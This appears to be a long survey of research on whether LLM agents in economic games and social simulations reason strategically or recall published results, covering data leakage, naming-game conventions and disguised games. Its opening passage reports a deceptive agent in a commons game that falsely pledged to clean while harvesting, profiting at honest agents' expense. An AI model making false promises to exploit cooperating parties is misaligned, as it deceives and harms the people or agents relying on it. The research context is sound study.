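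In a second game, four agents shared a supply of apples. Each round, an agent could harvest for itself or clean up pollution. Cleaning earned the agent nothing, but it kept the apples growing. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round when the agents could not exchange messages and 7.13 when they could, while the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested.

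The other agents could see who had harvested in earlier rounds, so the messages didn't hide the deceiver's record. But the agents couldn't punish the deceiver without also hurting themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can stop cooperating with one dishonest partner, whereas an agent that stops cleaning leaves fewer apples for everyone.

The lies may not have caused the deceiver's gain. All four agents could send messages, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that groups without a deceiver also cleaned too much when they could talk. The three honest agents may have encouraged one another to clean, in which case the deceiver would have gained even if it had said nothing. Letting everyone except the deceiver send messages would show how much its promises added to its gain.

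## Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Zhao and colleagues listed the theories of business and society that their restaurant town matched. They suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the popular theories and their standard examples from the psychology, sociology and economics in its training text, and that the prompts merely triggered them. They raised this about the behaviour of individual managers, such as copying a rival or catering to diners' tastes, and did not test it. The team hoped that agents would discover new theories, but if this suspicion is right, agreement with established theories is not evidence that they can.

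### How a known result can reappear

Researchers call the problem data leakage. A model's training data may contain the test, or the findings that the test is meant to reproduce. The argument has four steps:

1. Published findings, and many summaries of them, are in the training data.
2. The model can recognise from the prompt which situation it is in.
3. It can then produce the behaviour that the literature reports for that situation.
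4. The appearance of this behaviour therefore doesn't show that the process behind it in people also took place in the simulation.

The first step is close to certain for a game as famous as the trust game, and researchers can test the second by asking the model. The third may not follow, because a model that can state a finding may still fail to reproduce it when it plays a participant. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tests both abilities on 30 tasks built from classic social-science studies. The model predicts the direction of an effect in one condition and plays the participants in the other. The study describes a gap between predicting an effect and reproducing it, because a simulated person can have the right beliefs and still apply a different decision rule.

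Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found a gap between how models predict people will play the trust game and how the models play it in those people's roles. They asked three open models how traits such as age, education and openness would affect the amount a sender gives, and then had the same models play 50 personas with those traits. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions put groups of personas in the same order as their actual gifts. The median correlation across traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. For education, the correlation was negative in all three models. Some traits hardly affected the gifts, so the order of the groups was partly chance, but the results don't suggest that the models simply act on their stated beliefs.

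When Mannekote and colleagues put a model's own predictions into its prompt, the larger Llama's correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80, while Gemma's fell from 0.40 to almost zero. Leakage could therefore explain a familiar result, but anyone who proposes it for a particular experiment needs evidence that the model used what it knew.

### Twenty-four agents and a letter

The most detailed dispute about leakage concerns an experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The researchers used the naming game, in which players try to pick the same name for something. Earlier experiments had shown that groups of people settle on a shared name, and that a determined minority of about 25% can replace it.

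Each group had 24 agents running on the same model. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five interactions. It described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and did not mention a group.

With all four models, every agent in a group ended up using the same letter, although the rules didn't reward agreement across the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a convention. They then reduced the list to Q and M and found that groups tended to settle on M, even though new agents with no memory chose both letters about equally often. They call this collective bias. They also started groups on one letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other, to see how many it took to overturn the convention.

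| Model | New agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The bias is clear in the three Llama models but uncertain in Claude, because a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

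### Asking the models what they recognise

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be reproducing what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and most gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, but fewer predicted the final outcome.

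This is good evidence that the models could identify the kind of game they were playing, but weaker evidence that they took their strategy from what they had read. Someone who had never heard of coordination games could work out from the payoffs alone that a player should repeat a letter that has just worked if the partner is likely to do the same. The first question also invites the model to name a theory, while the game prompt does not.

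The word "equivalent" in the title is fair, because such a test can establish only that leakage and genuine adaptation would look the same. Barrie and Törnberg's abstract goes further and calls leakage the better explanation, but that doesn't follow from the models' ability to recognise the game.

Models can often tell what a simulation is for. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six 2026 models the instructions from all 576 studies in its audit and asked for the purpose of each simulation. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Some instructions probably make the purpose obvious to any reader. The 2026 models may also have been trained on the studies, so the older models that originally took part might have recognised fewer of them.

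### Would knowing the game produce agreement?

In Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. The team argues that the models were therefore not drawing on the naming-game literature, which is mostly about large groups. But the prompt had told the models they were playing with Player 2, and two-player coordination games are also standard textbook material. The answers make it unlikely that the agents were repeating what they had read about populations, though they may still have used what they knew about two-player games.

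The reply's better argument is that a group of agents acting on that knowledge would never agree. GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players "lock in" to their first success. If agents did that, some pairs would lock in to one letter and some to another.

A more flexible version of the rule also fails. In a test of Llama 3.1, agents with one past interaction repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and changed letters after a failure 97.3% of the time. If all agents always followed this rule, looking only at their latest interaction, an agent using Q and one using M would swap letters when they met, and the number of agents using each letter would not change. A group that began with 12 agents on each letter would always have 12 on each.

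To agree, agents must use more of their memory. Suppose 60% of a group uses M, and every agent picks whichever letter most of its last five partners chose. An agent will then choose M about 68% of the time. As these new choices fill the agents' memories, the share rises to about 81% and then 95%. No agent needs to know that the group exists. Following the majority is a common habit that a model could easily have learned from text.

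Later work supports this division between local habits and group results. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces the model with a fixed table that gives the probability of each word for every possible memory, and reports that the table closely reproduces the real models' dynamics. A table can't recognise a game or recall a theory halfway through, so the agreement arises from many local responses acting on one another. Those responses may still come from what the model has read.

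Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code contains a rule that trims an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which would make repetition trivial. The reply defends trimming as a standard part of the naming game, but the original paper describes it only for the simple mathematical model used as a comparison, and says that the language models saw the whole list every time. The Llama 3.1 results also suggest that the language models' lists weren't trimmed. Groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents, which they couldn't have done if Q had been the only letter left to them.

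### Which letter wins

Those Llama 3.1 groups are also the clearest evidence against a memorised strategy. They switched to M even though every agent's memory contained only successes with Q and, according to the models' own output, the best move after a success is to repeat it.

The evidence from committed minorities is slightly less decisive. Their success rules out agents that stick to an agreed letter whatever happens, but agents that copy recent partners would also switch if the minority were large enough. The size needed is more informative. If the models had reproduced the published human result, a minority of around 25% should have been enough in every case. The figures ranged from 2% to 67%, with Claude closest to the human result at 21%.

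Of all the results, collective bias is the one leakage explains least well, because there is no published finding that M beats Q for the agents to repeat. Training in a broader sense could still be responsible. Llama 3.1 agents with two past failures in memory chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in those memories were swapped and the order kept the same, the agents chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen M in the first case as often as Q in the second. The asymmetry must come from the model, even though it doesn't show in an agent's first choice.

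*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) follows up on this with pairs of competing words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that, in this follow-up, interaction can strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where single agents are neutral. Above a certain group size, the group always ends up with the same word. That size ranges from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The paper attributes this result to preferences inherited from training, which agents amplify by shaping one another's memories.

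So the critics' evidence applies to the agents' individual moves, which could well come from reading about coordination, but not to the choice of letter or the size of the minority needed to change it. The agreement of the whole group is an intermediate case, because it depends on suitable habits in individual moves but doesn't require the agents to know the result.

### Games with a famous answer

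Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose a coordination game partly to limit leakage, because an agent can't learn from the literature which of several equivalent letters to pick. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, where typical human behaviour is well known. In informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in that game. The researchers mention this only in a footnote and describe the tests as non-systematic, but it is a notable concession because they are arguing against leakage.

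As with the ultimatum game, a model that has read about the trust game has plenty to recognise it by. Xie and colleagues began their prompt with "You're taking part in an experiment" and wrote that the money comes from "the study group". The first player gets $10 and the amount sent is tripled, as in the original 1995 study. The other games also keep details from the human studies. The risk game has the same four payoffs, and the choice between a person and a bet has the same odds of 46%. The instruction to forget that it is an AI and be a human character also gives the model a reason to do what participants did.

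Xie and colleagues report no test of whether their models recognised the games. Exposure to published results in training could explain the direction of their main effects, such as larger gifts when the receiver can repay, but it explains the amounts less well. GPT-4 gave far more in the dictator game than people do, so if it drew on published results, it didn't follow them closely. A general habit of generosity, or the likeable personas, would explain that gift better than memory of the average human gift.

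For economists who want a stand-in for human participants, a model would be useful in situations that haven't been studied, since they already know how people play the trust game. A model can do well in famous games by remembering how people play them, so its success there is poor evidence of how well it would predict behavior in new situations. One way around this problem is to test models on disguised or newly generated games.

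The managers in CompeteAI had no particular result to recall, because no famous experiment has two restaurants competing for 50 diners. They could still draw on a great deal of general advice. One manager planned to focus on "a few high-quality, signature dishes" to set the restaurant apart, a plan that could have come from almost any guide to running a restaurant.

The dominance of one restaurant is more like the agreement on a letter, because a single customer who has read about the Matthew effect can't produce it. It might arise if many customers prefer well-rated restaurants, a preference common in ordinary writing about food. Repeating the experiment with a current model would add another problem, because the paper and its code have been public for years and may be in the model's training data.

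### Can the agents' explanations settle it?

An agent's explanation of its choice may not show whether it recalled an answer or worked one out. Xie and colleagues treat the agents' written beliefs, desires and intentions as evidence of reasoning. They quote the persona that gave all $10 and an analyst persona that noted it knew nothing about the other player and gave $5.

Such passages make it unlikely that the agents chose their gifts at random. Xie and colleagues also suggest that agents share people's underlying reasoning, but the evidence for this is thin. They chose one high and one low gift as illustrations, and they don't compare the agents' reasons with reasons written by human players. A reader who already knows that the gift was $10 will also find it easy to see how the reasons led to that amount. A stricter test would hide the amounts and ask readers to guess them from the reasons.

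CompeteAI's quoted analyses have the same weakness. A manager that correctly notes that its rival's ribs are popular has understood the daily report. But the program prompts every manager for an analysis each day, and even a sound one may not determine the next menu.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, raise this objection to the trust study, citing research in which models' explanations were unreliable guides to their behaviour. Their own experiment suggests that asking for an explanation may also change the choice being explained. Pairs of models decided how many points to put into a shared pool, and were told that their partner was either another AI or a copy of themselves. When the models had to give reasons first, this label changed their average contributions by as much as 4.2 points out of 10. In a second version without reasons, the largest change was 1.3 points.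 For that version, Long and Teplica also reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the rules each round, so the missing reasons may not explain the difference.

For a related reason, the naming-game team made agents answer first and explain afterwards, so that a written argument could not bias the choice. They also limited each answer to six tokens (short pieces of text), which left almost no room for an explanation.

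### Where reasons and decisions part

Checking a stated reason is difficult in a trust game because no rule connects "I believe in people" with sending $10 rather than $7. Checking is easier in poker. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em and write out each turn their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the price, raise if it was more than five percentage points above, and otherwise call. The program then carried out an action that the model stated separately from this written decision.

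Agents nearly always did what they said they had decided to do. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from Haiku's ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch was 26%, because the prose often mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one.

The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one example, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the price at about 17%, and restated the rule, under which it should clearly have raised. It then called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". Haiku broke the rule it had stated in 11% of its decisions, and these cases made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify. The figures for DeepSeek-Reasoner were 3% and 8%.

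All but one of Haiku's 218 violations were too cautious, whereas an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out remarks about the quality of the hand cut the violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so at least part of the caution was a habit that instructions could suppress.

The rule is crude, and a sensible player might often call with a 42% chance against several opponents, so Haiku may have been following ordinary poker advice instead of the formula. If so, the numbers and the rule it had just written out did not determine its move, and a reader who saw only those lines would have predicted the wrong one.

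### When the reason is part of the role

A model's explanation can follow a social script, just as its choice can. Models learn from text in which people often justify what they do, and a compassionate doctor who gives money away in a story usually says something about kindness. A model playing that doctor can produce both the gift and the explanation because both suit the character. The two will then agree even if the explanation had no influence on the gift.

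Game theory also has stock answers, such as the solution to a one-round game that o1-mini gave in a ten-round trust game. The derivation appears in so many textbooks that a model can reproduce every step without checking whether it applies. The models that said they had relied on the literature in the ultimatum game may also have been giving a stock answer, since citing research is a natural way to answer a question about a famous experiment.

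Written reasons can still affect what an agent does. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's prices moved when they changed the plans in its prompt. A similar test for the trust study would be to replace a persona's stated belief that the receiver will repay with a belief that the receiver won't, and measure how much the gift falls. A large fall would show only that the model uses the belief, which could still come from a published average.

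### Economics students read too

Barrie and Törnberg end their critique by noting that people also learn from social science, which partly weakens the critique. They cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. The sociologist Anthony Giddens saw it as a basic condition of his field that its ideas become part of the behaviour they describe.

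A student who learned about equilibria in a lecture may still be able to reason about them, and a model that has read the answer may understand it. Leakage also doesn't undermine claims about how the model tends to behave. If a company's pricing agent keeps prices high, the company has the same problem whether the agent worked out the strategy or picked it up from a textbook.

Researchers can compare economics students with people who never took the course, and leave the students out of a study if their training would distort it. They can't do this with GPT-4, because no version of it was trained on everything except behavioural economics. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable unless researchers control the training data. Training one model with the literature on these games and another without it would make the comparison possible.

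## Which tests can separate recall from strategic reasoning?

If the familiar response to a game is also the best one given the payoffs, an agent that chooses it could be recalling the response or reasoning about the payoffs. Researchers therefore need games where recall and reasoning lead to different actions. The easiest way to make one is to keep a well-known story and change its payoffs.

### A smaller prize for betrayal

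In the layout experiment's prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more.

Now cut the lone defector's 5 points to 2 and keep everything else, including the story about two prisoners. Defecting now brings 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so cooperating is better when

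3p > 1 + p

which means when p is above one half. An experimenter could tell agents that only points count, that the game lasts one round, and that the partner is a program that cooperates 30% or 80% of the time. The average points would be:

| Partner cooperates | Prize of 5: cooperate | Prize of 5: defect | Prize of 2: cooperate | Prize of 2: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
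| 80% of the time | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Cooperating is right in only one of the four cases, when the prize is 2 and the partner usually cooperates. An agent that has memorised "defect" gets that case wrong, and one that always cooperates gets the other three wrong. An agent that copies its partner's likely move fails when the prize is 5 and the partner usually cooperates. To get all four right, an agent has to use both the payoffs and the information about the partner.

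Telling the agent how likely its partner is to defect makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the agent doesn't have to predict the partner's behavior. In a harder version, the partner is another player who wants points. The agent would then have to work out for itself that the partner has less reason to defect when the prize is small.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to several games. It uses four versions of each: the standard game, one with a new story and labels, one that also changes the numbers, and one in which the behaviour known from human studies is no longer advantageous. In the last version of the ultimatum game, for example, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. The researchers also ask each model separately whether it can name the game, and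 in one condition they tell it the name before it plays.

The study's altered prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. This would expose a model that defects out of habit, but a model that cooperates out of habit would appear to be following the payoffs. The ultimatum game has a different problem, which the study acknowledges. The same model makes the offers and responds to them, so if it always offers an even split, it may never face an offer where recall and reasoning from the payoffs would lead to different responses.

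*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prison story but swaps two of the jail terms, so that a lone defector serves five years and a lone cooperator goes free. If mutual cooperation still brings one year each and mutual defection three, a prisoner serves at most one year by cooperating and at least three by defecting. A model that recognizes the story as a prisoner's dilemma and recalls the usual answer, to defect, would therefore choose the wrong action.

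The reverse test changes something that shouldn't matter. For example, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves every best response unchanged. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five widely used commercial models cooperated at substantially different rates when the scale changed, and that the size of the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt. This result counts against the idea that the models chose by comparing average payoffs, but it doesn't rule them out as stand-ins for people, who may also play differently for larger sums.

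### Games without a published answer

Researchers can also avoid famous games by generating payoff tables at random. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, a table of numbers and asked how likely each player should be to choose each action.

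This table shows what the row player wins:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | −1 | 3 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top 40% of the time and the column player chooses Left half the time. Neither can then gain by switching, and the row player wins 1 point on average. To score other answers, Nie and colleagues calculate

E = (b − w) / 2r

where b is the most the row player could win against the proposed column strategy, w is the least the column player could hold the proposed row strategy to, and r is the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in the table. An answer counts as correct if E is below 0.10. If the model proposes Top and Left with certainty, b is 4, w is −2 and r is 6, so E is 0.5 and the answer fails. Proposing fifty-fifty for both players gives an E of about 0.04, which passes.

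The model got four attempts at each of 50 games, and its best attempt counted.

| Games solved | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probabilities for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

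The untrained model did far worse than a rule that looks only at the worst number in each row or column. That rule is exactly right in about two thirds of random 2 × 2 games, those in which neither player needs to randomize between moves. The fall from 34% to 10% is too large to be chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model matched the new game to the examples instead of calculating. Another possibility is that the examples led the model to answer without working anything out, because they showed only tables and answers.

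Nie and colleagues conclude that the untrained model retrieves the answers to named games, on which they report perfect accuracy. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for its failure on random games. Textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma usually have a simple answer, while many of the random games need exact probabilities in a strict data format. Formatting errors alone can sharply lower a score. The larger Qwen3-32B produced a valid answer only 8% of the time, and Nie and colleagues decline to treat its near-zero result as a measure of reasoning. A fairer comparison would use one format throughout and present matching pennies, a famous zero-sum game, first with its usual numbers and then with new ones.

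Training greatly improved the model's scores. Every training step used a new table, so the model couldn't memorise the test games, and it solved most 5 × 5 games although it had trained only on smaller ones. Rewarding it for a low E without showing it any solutions also helped, but the results varied widely, with three training runs scoring 58%, 40% and 14% on 5 × 5 games. Reordering the rows and columns or rescaling the payoffs hardly affected the trained models' scores.

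The trained models nearly always failed on 12 × 12 games. To find out why, Nie and colleagues hid 3 × 3 games inside 12 × 12 tables by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The model trained on solved games got 95% of these right on average, compared with 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games. When the same 3 × 3 block sat in an otherwise random table, success was 6%, so finding a familiar-looking corner wasn't enough. The model had learned to discard bad actions, but it may have used a shortcut, because the added rows contained only numbers below the original minimum and many numbers in the added columns were above the original maximum.

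Random payoffs help separate recall from strategic reasoning only if the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random games and randomly assigns the names Circle and Square to the actions. But its prisoner's dilemma prompt states the Nash equilibrium, a problem the paper discusses. An agent that defects after reading this prompt may only be following a hint.

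The 11 random games in *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) separate recall from strategic reasoning better than its classic games do. Liu, Du and colleagues argue that classic games can't leak from training data because each is a class of games, not one particular payoff table. But their prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, which also appear in the example above and in many textbooks.

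New games can also test whether models can stand in for people, as long as people are given the same games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) asked people and models to predict the payoffs of 121 new games. Of the language models tested, OpenAI's o1 came closest to both people's judgements and the correct values, but it was still well short of perfect.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

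A game stays the same when only its description changes. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had models play tic-tac-toe as a number game. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking a cell. A harder version added 5 to each number, which raised the winning total to 30. Another version turned the sums into a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

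Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent. The table compares the ordinary game with the version that adds 5. It shows how often the models chose a best available move, excluding positions where every move was equally good, and how often their reasoning summaries named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Good moves, ordinary game | Good moves, disguised game | Named tic-tac-toe in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
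| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 41% |

Four of the six models played the disguised game at least as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe, while the two weakest roughly doubled their error rates. With the plain 1-to-9 version, five of the six named tic-tac-toe in more than 80% of summaries. This isn't surprising, since that version is an old puzzle often used to teach its equivalence to tic-tac-toe.

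Rada and Lisý therefore accept that their disguises don't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. They point out that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only a quarter of its summaries and still played almost perfectly, which would be odd if it depended on remembered positions. But a model can recognise a game without naming it. A sharper comparison would check whether a single model chose better moves when its summary named the game than when it didn't. The models also wrote more before each move as the disguise got harder. They may have used the extra text to look ahead or to translate the numbers back into a grid.

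Models don't necessarily play a famous game well, either. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Does the action follow from the belief?

An agent may have the right information and still fail to reason strategically because it doesn't act on what it believes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests for this in games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. The opponent chooses each action with a fixed, hidden probability, which the model can estimate from past rounds. The researchers ask the model for its estimate, calculate the best response to that estimate, and compare it with the model's actual choice.

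GPT-5.4 mini gave up expected payoff by departing from its stated beliefs in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three. Part of this increase arises because beliefs matter in more of the three-action games. With random payoffs, half of two-action games have one action that is best whatever the opponent does, so the player can ignore its belief. When each player has three actions, this is true of only one game in nine. If all the mistakes fell in games where the belief mattered, the rates in those games would be about 17% and 32%. The third action still seems to make it harder to choose an action based on a belief, but by less than the raw rates suggest.

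Older open models did much worse. The researchers estimated these models' beliefs from their internal activity and found that acting on those beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of two-action games. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 34% of the way from random to perfect play, although its estimated beliefs were good enough for almost perfect play.

These models had to answer with a single letter, and some of their difficulty came from a preference for one letter. Llama usually gave the best action a high probability when it was labelled A and a much lower one when it was labelled B. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly avoided this bias. A test that allows only a one-letter answer can therefore make a preference for a letter look like a failure to reason.

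Models can also choose well without making the inference that seems necessary. In one version, the opponent was one of two types with different payoff tables, and a model had to work out how each type would play to tell which it faced. The models sometimes did little better than guess the type, yet Llama picked the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have relied only on the opponent's earlier moves.

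That shortcut works because the opponent never reacts. A model can make a sound decision by estimating a fixed probability and choosing the action with the higher average payoff, without considering what the other player wants.

### Responding to someone else's prize

A better test of strategic reasoning changes only the other player's incentives. In matching pennies, the row player wins if the two choices match, and the column player wins if they differ. Suppose the experimenter greatly raises the row player's prize for a match on Top and Left. The column player's own payoffs stay the same, but a column player who expects the row player to try for the larger prize should now avoid Left.

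*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) ran this kind of game with and without written reasoning. As column players answering immediately, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron chose Left 52% to 56% of the time even when the row player's prize was large. They played as if the prize had no effect on the row player's choices, a mistake people often make too. Gemma 4 chose Left about 30% of the time, but the evidence that it was responding to the prize is weak.

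With written reasoning, the wording of the prompt hardly mattered once the prizes were large. The researchers tried 12 versions and found a detectable difference between them in 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. The layout of a persona had a far bigger effect on cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, consistent choices don't necessarily show deep strategic reasoning. As the row player, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to most prompts, which a column player could exploit by never choosing Left.

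CHBench measures the depth of strategic reasoning from choices across 15 games. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player. Under one of the benchmark's two statistical models, six language models from the GPT-4o period had average levels between 0.7 and 1.1 when they had no record of earlier rounds.

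A player reasoning at level 1 assumes the opponent chooses at random, so it only needs to pick the action with the highest average payoff in its own table and can ignore the opponent's payoffs. When the models could see earlier rounds, all six average levels rose, to between 1.0 and 1.5. The models may have thought further ahead or responded to the opponent's past moves, and the scores can't distinguish between the two.

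### When the game might end at any moment

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how long a prisoner's dilemma was likely to last. They entered models in tournaments with ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. After each of five phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the moves so far, and the chance that the match would end after each round.

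The probability of another round, δ, determines whether cooperation can earn more points than defection. Against a partner that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, the average total is 3/(1 − δ) points for cooperating throughout and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) for defecting throughout. Cooperating earns more when δ is above one half. The table gives both totals, ignoring the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, next to how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated.

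| Chance of ending after each round | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros give three grounds for thinking that the models reasoned instead of relying on memory. One is that the models faced unpredictable opponents, including other language models, in matches of uncertain length, so they couldn't have memorised what to do. But a short memorised rule can work against unfamiliar opponents. Tit-for-tat takes two lines of code, and it did well in tournaments whose other entrants its author had not seen.

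Payne and Alloui-Cros's second ground is that the models played in different styles although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. But each model could have learned a different habit from it. GPT-4o mini's cooperation when matches were almost certain to end looks more like a habit than a calculation. Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that its cooperation rose to 96%, but this may be because most of those matches lasted one round, so it had few chances to retaliate.

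Third, they cite the explanations that the models wrote before each move, which often discussed the opponent's pattern and the time left. But a model could write such commentary from familiarity with the game. A mistake by Gemini is stronger evidence. When the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrongly calculated that it would last four rounds on average (the correct figure is 1.33) and cooperated, which would have been reasonable in a four-round match. This suggests that the calculation influenced the move, though it is a single example.

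Gemini's change of behaviour is stronger evidence than any of the three grounds. The makeup of the tournament can't explain it, because most decisions in the shortest matches were opening moves, made before the model knew anything about its opponent. The relevant difference in the prompt was one number. Still, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and "cooperate in long games, defect in short ones" is probably the best-known lesson of this literature, so Gemini may have recalled it.

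Changing the payoffs as well would distinguish applying that lesson from calculating. If the chance of ending stays at 75% but the prize for betrayal falls from 5 to 3.5, defecting against the same unforgiving partner earns about 3.8 points, while cooperating still earns 4. An agent that calculates should then cooperate if it expects this kind of partner, whereas one that merely associates short games with defection would keep defecting.

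Before interpreting cooperation in a repeated game, researchers need to check what the agents know about when it ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined a game in which models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15. An earlier draft had described a known upper limit on the number of rounds, which would make constant defection the equilibrium, but nobody had told the models about the limit. Cooperation can be a best response when players don't know of a limit, so the result no longer showed a departure from equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids this problem by stating either a fixed number of rounds or the probability of continuing.

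Experimenters can vary the opponent in the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 fixed strategies, so that every model faces the same behaviour. Some are unusual enough that familiar habits work badly against them, such as one that does the opposite of whatever the other player did last. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat averages only 2.25 points a round against this strategy, while constant defection earns 5 from the second round on. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection soon falls to 1 point a round, while cooperation earns 3. To do well against both opponents, an agent has to find out which one it faces.

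In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies. When an opponent changed strategy, the models adjusted within a few rounds, although people adapted better.

### Can a model recall and reason at once?

A model can recognise a game and still reason about it. For example, it may recognise a prisoner's dilemma, remember that the length of the game matters, and then use the number of rounds given in the prompt to choose its move.

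A learned pattern can also function as reasoning. If a model learned to play entirely from text but correctly changes its choice whenever the payoffs, the partner or the length of the game change, it would be pointless to insist that it only follows a pattern, because the purpose of strategic reasoning is to find the best response to new incentives. The trained model of Nie and colleagues did this for small tables. The profit-maximising o1-mini that never sent a dollar did not, because its argument was valid for a different game from the one it was playing.

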